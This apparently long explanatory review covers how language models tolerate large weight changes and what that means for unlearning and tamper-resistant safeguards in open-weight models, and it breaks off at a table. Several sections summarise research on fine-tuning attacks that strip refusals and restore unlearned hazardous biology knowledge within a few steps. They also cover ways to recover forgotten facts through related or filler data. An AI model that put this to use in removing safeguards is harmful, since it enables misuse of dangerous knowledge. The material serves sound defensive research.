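# What tolerance to large weight changes implies for unlearning and tamper-resistant safeguards

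## What are weight changes, unlearning and tamper resistance?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A mid-sized model has about eight billion weights. Developers often add safeguards, which are further training or edits meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as help with making a biological weapon. But anyone who has the weights can keep training them, which may undo the safeguards. This problem is most pressing for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter.

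Language models often keep working after large changes to their weights, which affects how long safeguards last. Researchers disagree about whether this tolerance helps the people who build safeguards or the people who want to remove them.

### Weights as a point in space

A model's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point in small steps. At each step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates how to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the model's error on them, and makes that adjustment. Over many thousands of steps, the point moves from a random start to a place where the model predicts text well.

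How far a model's weights have moved is usually measured by the relative weight change, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the original weights, ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖. Length means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. For example, a model with only three weights, (2, 3, 6), has length √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. If training moves the weights to (2.2, 2.7, 6.6), the change is (0.2, −0.3, 0.6). Its length is 0.7, so the relative weight change is 0.1. A value of 0 means that nothing moved. *LENS* (2026) explains in an appendix on retrained networks that a value of 1 means the change is as long as the original weights. Setting every weight to zero and doubling every weight both give exactly 1.

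Training stages move the weights by very different amounts on this scale. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured publicly released models at successive training stages. Long stretches of pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, moved the weights by about 0.37. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, moved them by about 0.15. Training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, moved them by roughly 0.001.

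The cosine between two sets of weights, a second measure of change, shows a similar pattern. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports cosines of 0.99 or more between seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, compared with 0.20 to 0.60 for models specialized in mathematics and coding that had trained on far more data. If the two sets of weights are equally long, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a relative change of about 0.14, and the specialized models' cosines correspond to changes of roughly 0.9 to 1.3.

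However, the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect. In the three-weight example, moving only the last weight, from 6 to 6.7, also gives a relative change of 0.1, but the resulting model may behave quite differently. Shiromani tried to measure this difference by calculating how many times more each real update shifted the model's predictions than random changes of the same size did. The ratio was close to 1 for the pretraining stretches, about 5 for supervised fine-tuning, and between 378 and 22,570 for one widely used method of preference training. A small change in the right direction can therefore have effects that a large random change can't, which matters for almost all of the discussion of tampering below.

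### Fine-tuning, refusal and unlearning

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. Most of it is unrelated to safety. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its own support tickets so that it answers customers better. Safety fine-tuning uses the same process to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It targets the model's behaviour, and the knowledge needed to answer those requests may well still be in the weights.

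Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave the safety argument for it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Users can get around refusal training with adversarial prompts, but a model that has lost the hazardous knowledge can give little help even if it stops refusing. They proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, where a company can apply it before serving the model from its own servers. Making unlearning hold up in published weights is a much more demanding goal.

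The strict definition of unlearning comes from work on privacy and data deletion. The full training data D is split into a forget set F, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set R, on which performance should stay the same. Success is judged against a model trained from scratch on R alone. Because training involves chance, retraining could produce a range of models, described by a probability distribution. Exact unlearning requires the altered model to follow the same distribution, while approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions to be within some tolerance under a stated measure of distance. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models.

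Much of what is called unlearning doesn't attempt either. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers now use "unlearning" for several different things, including making certain outputs less likely, scrambling a model's internal representations of a topic, overwriting facts and training refusals. None of these guarantees that the model matches one retrained from scratch, and a low score on questions about the forget set doesn't establish that it does. The retrained model might still use general knowledge to answer some of those questions partly correctly, whereas a model that refuses everything scores near zero and resembles the retrained model less. They also describe a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. If it can no longer answer the same questions but still solves hard problems of that kind, and a model retrained without the solutions could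 not, the solutions still influence it.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict sense. The literature on tampering mostly uses the looser one, partly because hazardous knowledge has no clean boundary in the training data. For example, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 1,600 passages from biology papers to remove hazardous biology, and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text to represent everything the model should keep. The biology passages are a sample of the subject, not a list of what the model learned from. The strict definition is still useful, because a model never trained on the material provides a baseline for how slowly the knowledge should come back if it has really been removed.

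One measurement that recurs in these experiments is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues first released 4,157 of them, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. Guessing scores 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it could help build one.

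Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. It is a quick check on whether a model still works after its weights change. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (Aizpurua, Singh and Orús, 2026) reports that replacing the values in each main weight matrix of an eight-billion-weight model with a few dozen shared values raised perplexity only from 8.64 to 9.08.

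### What tamper resistance asks for

In this literature, tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that undermines a safeguard. Tamper resistance is how much data, compute or skill it takes to do this through the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early formal definition for language models like today's chatbots. A defender releases a model with a safeguard, and an attacker with full access to the weights tries to lower the model's safety score within a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. The safeguard counts as tamper-resistant if the score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks.

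The safety score depends on the kind of safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues used the model's error on WMDP questions for restricted knowledge, and the share of harmful requests that still fail for refusals. A separate score tracks general capability. Without it, a model whose weights had been overwritten with random noise would count as perfectly tamper-resistant, even though it would be useless.

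The limit on the attacker's budget is just as necessary, because someone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch has no need to tamper with this one. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) therefore exclude such attackers, as well as those who could distill the model (train a new one to copy it). In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. It is hard to judge how onerous it is from the number of training steps. They point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows whether finding the training data would delay an attacker for long.

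Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published its weights. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o when an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. They note that it cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a key goal for open-weight models. Developers have begun to use some of the proposed methods, including in gpt-oss, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists their effectiveness against real-world misuse as a gap in the evidence.

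### Accidents and attacks

A developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose may unintentionally remove its safeguards, so that it complies with requests it used to refuse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this accidental tampering and distinguish it from malicious tampering, where the actor wants harmful behaviour from the start. Rosati and colleagues make much the same distinction between a "safety regime" and a "security regime".

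These settings need different guarantees. To protect against accidents, a safeguard has to survive the data and training settings that ordinary developers tend to choose. These developers aren't looking for its weak points, and most would presumably be glad to keep it. They could mix refusal examples into their data, or test the model afterwards and repair it. A safeguard that holds in nearly all such cases would be worth having even if a determined person could break it in an afternoon.

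An attacker trying to remove a safeguard will pick the data and settings that work best, try again after a failure and keep the most successful attempt. The guarantee therefore has to cover the worst case within the attacker's budget, and it must be built into the weights before release because the defender can't intervene afterwards. Hossain and colleagues simulated such an attacker by trying 40 training configurations for every pairing of attack and model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. Che and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuning could reverse unlearning within 16 steps.

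A safeguard's success against accidents is therefore weak evidence that it will resist attacks. Rosati and colleagues, for example, prove that their method slows ordinary fine-tuning, but also that an attacker who understands it can restore the original speed by making the model somewhat larger. Success against attacks is better evidence that a safeguard will withstand accidents, provided the attacks tested include ordinary fine-tuning as well as hostile fine-tuning.

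### Two readings of the same tolerance

What, then, does it mean for safeguards that a model can absorb large changes to its weights?

On the pessimistic reading, tolerance to large weight changes mostly helps the tamperer, who wants to remove the safeguard and keep the capabilities. If small changes ruined a model, removing a safeguard without wrecking everything else would take great precision. With a tolerant model, tampering can work despite crude data and badly chosen settings, and there may be a great many working versions nearby that lack the safeguard. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that random changes to the weights of large pretrained models often produce versions that are better at particular tasks, which offers some support for the idea that many working versions lie nearby. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced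 the gains, but matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights, by adding random biases to the model's output scores. The gains are therefore weak evidence about what lies near a model, although they are consistent with the model surviving the changes.

The optimistic reading is that the developer, who also has to keep the model useful, can make equally large weight changes. If a model tolerates only small changes, unlearning leaves it close to its original weights, and a little training may undo the unlearning. A model that tolerates large changes can be moved further, which might make the unlearning harder to undo. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, credit this argument to Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) but dispute it, because a random or destructive update also moves the weights a long way without selectively removing anything. Another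 reason for optimism is that if a model's behaviour in general survives large weight changes, its refusals might too.

Both readings depend on assumptions that may not hold. The pessimistic reading depends on the tamperer needing to make a large weight change. But if a safeguard came from preference training that moved the weights by a thousandth, a change of about that size might remove it, and even a fairly fragile model would tolerate that. The optimistic reading depends on large weight changes being slow to reverse, or on truly lost knowledge being slow to return. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a constructed counterexample to the claim about lost knowledge, in which a model that holds no information about an excluded dataset still recovers the missing ability in a single training step.

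The pessimistic and optimistic readings can be tested because they make different predictions. If the pessimists are right, models that tolerate larger weight changes should keep more of their general capability when their safeguards are removed. If the optimists are right about unlearning, then among equally useful unlearned models, those further from their original weights should relearn the removed knowledge more slowly. Both could be true, since refusals and knowledge may respond differently to weight changes.

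## How large a weight change can a language model absorb?

The damage from a weight change depends mostly on which weights change and how this affects the signals passing through the network, so no single number describes how large a change a language model can absorb. One eight-billion-weight model became only 8% worse at predicting text when researchers shuffled all the weights in one of its large matrices, yet a seven-billion-weight model collapsed when researchers set a few particular weights to zero. Random noise spread over a whole model can do measurable harm at a relative weight change of about 0.03, whereas long further training can produce a relative change of about 1 and leave a model that works well.

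### Replacing weights with a few shared values

Aizpurua and colleagues clustered the weights of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and its perplexity rose only from 8.64 to 9.08. The model has 32 successive layers, each with seven large weight matrices. For each matrix, the researchers used a standard algorithm called K-means to sort the weights into groups of similar values, then replaced every weight with its group's average. One matrix of 58.7 million weights ended up with 32 distinct values. They chose the number of groups separately for each matrix, so that clustering that matrix alone would raise perplexity by at most 0.5. They did not retrain the model afterwards.

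Clustering moves the weights only a short way. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, rounding them to the best 32 values gives a relative change of about 0.05. Clustering therefore shows that a model can do without exact weights, but not that it can absorb a large change. Some models also cluster less well. With 64 values per matrix, the perplexity of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 9.40 to 11.83. All three authors work for Multiverse Computing, which sells model compression, so they have a commercial interest in showing that exact weights are dispensable, though they do report the Qwen result and several outright failures.

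Their later experiments moved the weights much further. They kept the same groups and changed the 32 shared values in a single matrix in layer 10. The relative changes below are for that matrix alone. If its weights are of typical size, a relative change of 1 in the matrix is a relative change of less than 0.1 in the whole model.

| Change to one matrix in layer 10 | Relative change | Perplexity |
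|---|---|---|
| None (clustered model) | 0 | 9.08 |
| New random values, original order kept | 0.52 | 9.17 |
| All values halved | 0.5 | 9.18 |
| All values doubled | 1 | 9.59 |
| New random values, order not kept | 1.42 | 9.76 |
| Original values, reassigned to groups at random | 2.69 | 20.67 |

Keeping the order means the group with the largest value receives the largest new value, the next group receives the next largest, and so on. The authors conclude that this order matters more than the values themselves. However, the difference between 9.17 and 20.67 exaggerates the importance of order, because reassigning the values at random also gave some of the most extreme values to the most crowded groups, which made the variance of the weights about five times larger. When the variance stayed close to the original, losing the order raised perplexity only to 9.76.

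Another of their tests suggests that this matrix doesn't matter much for predicting ordinary text. When they randomly shuffled its weights, which keeps every value but destroys the pattern learned in training, perplexity rose to 9.82.

But perplexity can understate how much a model has lost. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, the clustered model scored 68.2%. It scored 66.6% with new values in the original order and 61.0% with new values in random order, although perplexity was still below 10. After the random reassignment it scored 24.5%. Aizpurua and colleagues did not measure any safety-related behaviour, so their results don't show whether refusals are more or less robust than knowledge.

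### Why distance is a poor guide to damage

Two experiments separate the effect of the weights' order from that of their overall size. The first replaced each shared value with the square root of its magnitude, keeping the sign. This preserves the order but makes small numbers much larger. A typical weight in this matrix rises from about 0.014 to about 0.12. The variance grew 55-fold and perplexity rose to 1,160. The second experiment shifted and shrank the warped values to match the original mean and variance, again without changing their order, and perplexity fell back to 9.09.

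The variance matters because each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. If one matrix becomes several times too large, its layer's output can outweigh everything else in the total. Llama has some protection against this because it divides the signals by their root mean square before each layer's main calculations, which brings them to a standard size. If a matrix's output went straight into this step, multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number would have practically no effect. In a real layer, the output is first added to the running total, so the protection is only partial. Even so, halving or doubling the layer-10 matrix did little harm.

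Distance does not directly measure order or variance, so it can wrongly rank how damaging changes are. In a compressed three-billion-weight version of Llama, randomly reassigning the values gave a relative change of 1.99 and a perplexity of 460, while replacing them with new random values gave a larger change, 3.10, but a perplexity of only 21. Across 28 changes to the layer-10 matrix of the full model, larger distances went with less damage once order, mean and variance were accounted for. This association may partly be an artefact, because distance and variance tend to rise together, but it does not support the idea that damage simply grows with distance.

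The effect also depends on which layer is changed. New random values raised perplexity to 9.76 in layer 10 but to 2,260 in layer 1. Even when the new values kept the original order, perplexity reached 11.30 in layer 1, compared with 9.17 in layer 10. The paper attributes this to accumulation, since an error in layer 1 distorts the input to the next layer, which passes on a further distorted signal, and so on through thirty more layers.

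The accumulation of error is probably only part of the explanation. Layer 30 was also more sensitive than layer 10, although it is almost at the end of the network and an error there has few layers left in which to accumulate. Randomly replacing its weights gave a perplexity of 47.30. When the weights of each layer in turn were shifted by the same amount, the earliest layer clearly had the largest effect on the final signals in a model with 135 million weights, but the pattern was much flatter in Llama.

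Changing several layers together can also do far more harm than changing any one of them alone. Replacing the shared values layer by layer from the end of the network, while keeping the order, multiplied perplexity by more than 100,000 after just two layers. When each matrix's original mean and variance were also matched, Llama's perplexity stayed within 1.6 times its starting value until 56% of the layers had changed. The 135-million-weight model's perplexity was five times its starting value after a third of the layers had changed, and the model had collapsed completely by about two thirds.

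### Noise and pruning across the whole model

Research on analog chips gives a more direct measure of tolerance, because these chips store every weight with a small error. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) modelled these errors by multiplying each weight by 1 + σZ, where Z is drawn independently for each weight from a standard normal distribution. The squared length of the change is then the sum of σ²Z²w² over all the weights w. Since Z² averages 1, the relative weight change is very close to σ. They applied the noise to the main matrices in every layer, but not to the parts that convert between tokens and signals.

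When noise with σ = 0.15 was applied to its weights, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. Noise with σ = 0.03 would reduce its accuracy by an estimated 2% of the original value. In Shiromani's measurements, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights about as far, yet it makes a model more useful.

Part of Llama's accuracy loss may come from producing text from left to right, because a wrong token stays in place and affects everything after it. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, starts with a masked passage and fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Its accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 62.8% under the same noise. Measured tolerance also depends on the test. A conventional model with just 125 million weights tolerated noise of 0.28 before its performance fell by 2%, but it was tested on predicting text, which is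 more forgiving than solving a problem in many steps.

A single layer can tolerate much larger changes. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures and has a language component with 13 billion weights. The noise was between 1.1 and 2 times the size of the weights it altered, and it affected between 10% and 100% of the layer's units. The mildest settings lowered naming accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the harshest left only 10–25% of answers correct. The damage was therefore gradual, even though the noise was larger than the weights.

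Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, permits larger changes across the whole model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jaiswal and colleagues that one can remove 30–50% of a pretrained model's weights without retraining before performance drops sharply. The smallest weights contribute little to the length of the weight vector. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest 30% gives a relative change of about 0.12, and removing the smallest half about 0.27.

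For a given number of removed weights, deleting the smallest ones makes the smallest possible change to the model's weights. Yet it usually performed worst of the pruning methods tested in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023). SparseGPT and Wanda, which also take into account the inputs each weight receives, kept perplexity close to the original in most models. One exception was Falcon 7B, whose perplexity rose from 19.93 to 85.68 when pruned with Wanda.

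Researchers can even delete whole layers. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers to remove. With the SLEB method, perplexity was 14.2 after removing three layers, 19.5 after six, 27.5 after nine and 58.1 after twelve. Removing the twelve layers chosen by another method raised perplexity to 305. If the weights in each layer have about the same norm, both twelve-layer removals are a relative change of about 0.6.

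A large weight change may damage a model's factual knowledge, which is what unlearning targets, before it damages other abilities. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that pruned or otherwise shrunken models lose their recall of facts before they lose the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. This fits the MMLU results above. A model that still writes fluently after a large change may have lost much of its knowledge, so its fluency is weak evidence of whether hazardous knowledge or safeguards survived.

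### Are there better models nearby?

Random noise sometimes appears to improve a model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola tested this with Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They define solution density as the probability that a random change improves a model's score on some task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ is the original set of weights, s is the score, and ε is noise drawn independently for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The density measurements used σ = 0.001. For a matrix whose weights are similar in magnitude to those in Llama's layer 10, this would be a relative change of about 0.07.

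The share of altered models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at the smallest size to 64% at the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the task is to write an equation that reaches a target number. If noise were as likely to raise a score slightly as to lower it, about half of the altered models would match or beat the original. So these figures mainly show that the larger models tolerated the noise.

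Gan and Isola's stronger evidence is that gains of several percentage points were also more common in larger models, and that changes which helped on one task tended to hurt on others. They describe large models as surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. They generated thousands of altered models, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. Some of the gains were superficial. In one GSM8K test, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong. They also found that their code had reused the same noise in matrices of the same shape, but a check with independent noise gave a similar result.

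Dufour and colleagues cast doubt on the thicket itself by getting much the same gains from adding random biases to a model's output scores. In a rerun with Gan and Isola's code, altering the weights and altering the outputs showed no statistically clear difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Altering the weights did better in three of the remaining six, and altering the outputs did better in the other three. The gains also didn't require changing the whole network. On Countdown, voting among altered versions of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%, and altering any one component of the first layer recovered at least 85% of that improvement.

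They also looked for structure among the 50 winners and found little: the winning changes were no more similar in direction than random ones. The best single altered model gained 11 percentage points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones, which suggests that much of the original gain was luck. Accuracy did not dip when they averaged the weights of two winners, but it also did not dip when they averaged two randomly chosen models.

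The evidence for tolerance itself still stands. On new Countdown questions, randomly altered models scored 69.4% on average and the original scored 67.7%. It remains unproven that the region around the original weights is full of models with distinct expertise. Dufour and colleagues don't rule this out, and their language experiments stopped at models with seven billion weights, well short of Gan and Isola's largest model.

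We can also infer little about larger changes from these experiments. At σ = 0.001, Dufour and colleagues could predict 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token by assuming that its output scores move in proportion to the noise. At σ = 0.006, this approximation predicted only 25.3%. Long retraining can change the weights well beyond the range where it works.

### Super weights

Some models stop working properly without a few particular weights. Yu and colleagues (2025) called these super weights, and Subramanian and colleagues set them to zero in five models. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five, from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B. The relative weight change is tiny. Setting a typical weight to zero in a seven-billion-weight model gives a relative change of about 0.00001, and doing the same to a weight a hundred times larger gives about 0.001.

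After this collapse, OLMo-7B was very bad at predicting text in general, but it could often still rank the right answer first among four options. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

It isn't clear how common super weights are. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the largest weights from five other models and found no measurable effect. Those models may lack super weights, or their super weights may not be among the largest, since size alone doesn't identify them. Yu and colleagues found the original super weights by looking for spikes in the network's internal signals. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples tested.

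Ordinary fine-tuning seems able to change a model's behaviour without touching its super weights, which are its most fragile, so these weights probably offer little protection against tampering. Training only the largest weights in OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy on ARC-Easy to the level of guessing, but training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it from 60.7% to 64.2%. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power, makes coordinated changes across whole matrices. It also improved accuracy, without changing the matrices that contain the super weights.

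### Three explanations of tolerance

Models might tolerate weight changes because of symmetry, redundancy or insensitivity. The experiments above don't settle how much each contributes, so the predictions below come from analysis rather than experimental results. The predictions differ on whether altered weights still hold the old knowledge.

Because of symmetries, different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Randomly reordering thousands of units changes the matrices involved by about 1.4 times their original norm, because the old and new weights have equal length and are nearly at right angles. Rescaling weights can also leave the outputs unchanged, which makes it harder to measure how flat a model's loss is. A change that follows a symmetry preserves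 all of the model's knowledge and refusals, so in that case distance from the original weights is not a measure of forgetting. But random noise and pruning almost never follow a symmetry exactly, so models must tolerate them for some other reason.

Redundancy means that several parts of a network do overlapping work. This would explain why Llama could lose the learned pattern in an entire matrix with so little loss of performance. It also fits the results of deleting layers, where the last three of twelve deletions did much more damage than the first three, perhaps because the early deletions had used up the spare capacity. (Accumulating errors could produce the same pattern.) If redundancy is the explanation, the remaining parts would still hold most of the old knowledge after a moderate change. An ability that seems to have vanished may only have become too weak to show, and a little retraining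 could strengthen it again. Knowledge with few redundant copies would be lost first, which might be why facts disappear before fluency.

Insensitivity means the output barely depends on some directions of change. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is almost always zero. Then w₂ can change a lot without visibly affecting the output. Random noise spreads over all directions, so most of it may fall on ones like this. If only 1% of directions mattered, noise with a relative change of 0.15 would produce a relative change of only about 0.015 along those directions. Training concentrates its changes on the directions that matter, and a super weight is an extreme example of such a direction.

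Insensitivity to a weight change doesn't show whether a model has kept its old knowledge, because insensitivity depends on which inputs one tests. If x₂ is zero for every input, changing w₂ removes nothing, and an unlearning method could move the weights a long way in such directions while leaving the hazardous knowledge intact. But x₂ might be zero in ordinary text and active only in text about virology. Changing w₂ could then destroy the model's knowledge of virology without affecting its general perplexity, which is what a developer trying to remove that knowledge wants.

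Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish these cases, and even a test on the removed subject can't show whether the knowledge is lost or only weakened. Some unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding them reverses it. A more revealing test is to retrain the altered model briefly and measure how fast the knowledge returns.

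## How quickly does unlearned knowledge return?

Unlearned knowledge usually returns within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes after a single step. A quick return is hard to interpret, because the model may have kept the knowledge but stopped expressing it, or it may have learned the material again. Whether a test can distinguish these two cases depends mostly on the fine-tuning data, which can be the forget set, part of it, related facts or unrelated text.

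### What the fine-tuning data can reveal

The simplest relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set and records how fast its score rises. This is a fair measure of the effort needed by an attacker who has that data. But the forget set contains the answers, so the model could be learning them afresh. One remedy is to compare it with a model that was retrained from scratch without the forget set and then given the same fine-tuning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its method, DareU, resisted relearning better than three older methods but less well than the retrained model, which suggests some of the knowledge had survived.

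Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for most tests, so researchers restrict the fine-tuning data instead. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports early experiments of this kind. In one, a small model unlearned ten TOFU authors and was then fine-tuned on a part of the forget set that never mentioned certain books. The model could name those books again. In another, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter series recovered the name "Hermione Granger" after fine-tuning on excerpts that left out every sentence containing either word. In both tests, the success rate exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell with further unlearning. On TOFU, it also fell when fine-tuning continued past about 40 steps.

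Hu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on data from outside the forget set. One model had memorized and then unlearned passages from a Harry Potter novel. Fine-tuning it on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4, helped it reproduce those passages. In a more artificial experiment, they taught a model lists of English names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists. Fine-tuning on lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought the pair back in every test. Women's names brought it back in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%, compared with 0% without fine-tuning.

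These results suggest that data on a related subject restores unlearned knowledge best, but the form of the sentences may matter more. BLUR, a relearning benchmark, reported that data closer in subject to the unlearned material recovered more of it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through a larger one took more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When the researchers gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

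A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the subject from the effect of the question type. The model was first trained to forget the full names of some TOFU authors, using 50 steps of gradient ascent (training that deliberately increases the error on the forget set). It was then fine-tuned either on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The first set recovered none of the forgotten names, but the second restored them within a few steps. The unlearning may have taught the model to avoid a type of answer, so that practice at giving that type of answer reversed the effect.

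If so, an ordinary developer could accidentally bring back unlearned knowledge by training on data about a different subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the forget set into varied sentence forms before unlearning. But TOFU's questions are unusually formulaic, so sentence form may matter less for knowledge a model learned from thousands of differently written papers.

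### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that makes new learning an unlikely explanation. It starts with a collection of independent facts, such as the years of events in the twentieth century. The founding year of the World Health Organization gives no clue to the year of the first moon landing. The test has four steps:

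1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Split them at random into a training set T and a validation set V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Ask it about V.

Nobody can work out the facts in V from those in T, so if the model answers questions about V correctly after fine-tuning on T, the information must already have been in its weights. The fine-tuning only pushes the model to output facts of that kind again.

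The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. U has removed the information if the unlearned weights say nothing about the answer:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a model has successfully unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the year been 1949. The definition only suits facts that can't be inferred from general knowledge.

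Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, RMU scrambles the model's internal signals on forget-set text, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. They limited the strength of each method so accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result.

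The main measure was the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method on historical dates, general academic questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The rate slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of these four-choice questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or roughly four-fifths of the original margin over guessing. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates.

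As a control, the researchers used randomly generated birthdays of invented people. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so learning some of the birthdays barely helped it guess the others. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was high after RMU. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, it was below 35%, about what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would achieve.

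Recently fine-tuned facts may therefore be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. TOFU and several other benchmarks fine-tune the model on the material before unlearning it, so they may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

The test can also detect knowledge that researchers have hidden on purpose. Deeb and Roger taught a model some birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then made it unlearn them by changing only that second half. The facts were still in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on T raised it to 83%. But the test might miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different way, since uncovering one fact would not help uncover another. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

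At least one later method has done much better on a test of this type. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) unlearned five topics, fine-tuned the model on two of them and asked 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The test is small, but this is far from the near-complete recovery that Deeb and Roger found.

### Eight methods against sixteen steps

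Che and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could reverse unlearning. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions of the model for each method, and picked the version with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. Their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table gives accuracy on the biology part of WMDP and conversation quality scores from the MT-Bench test.

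| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack | After strongest tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
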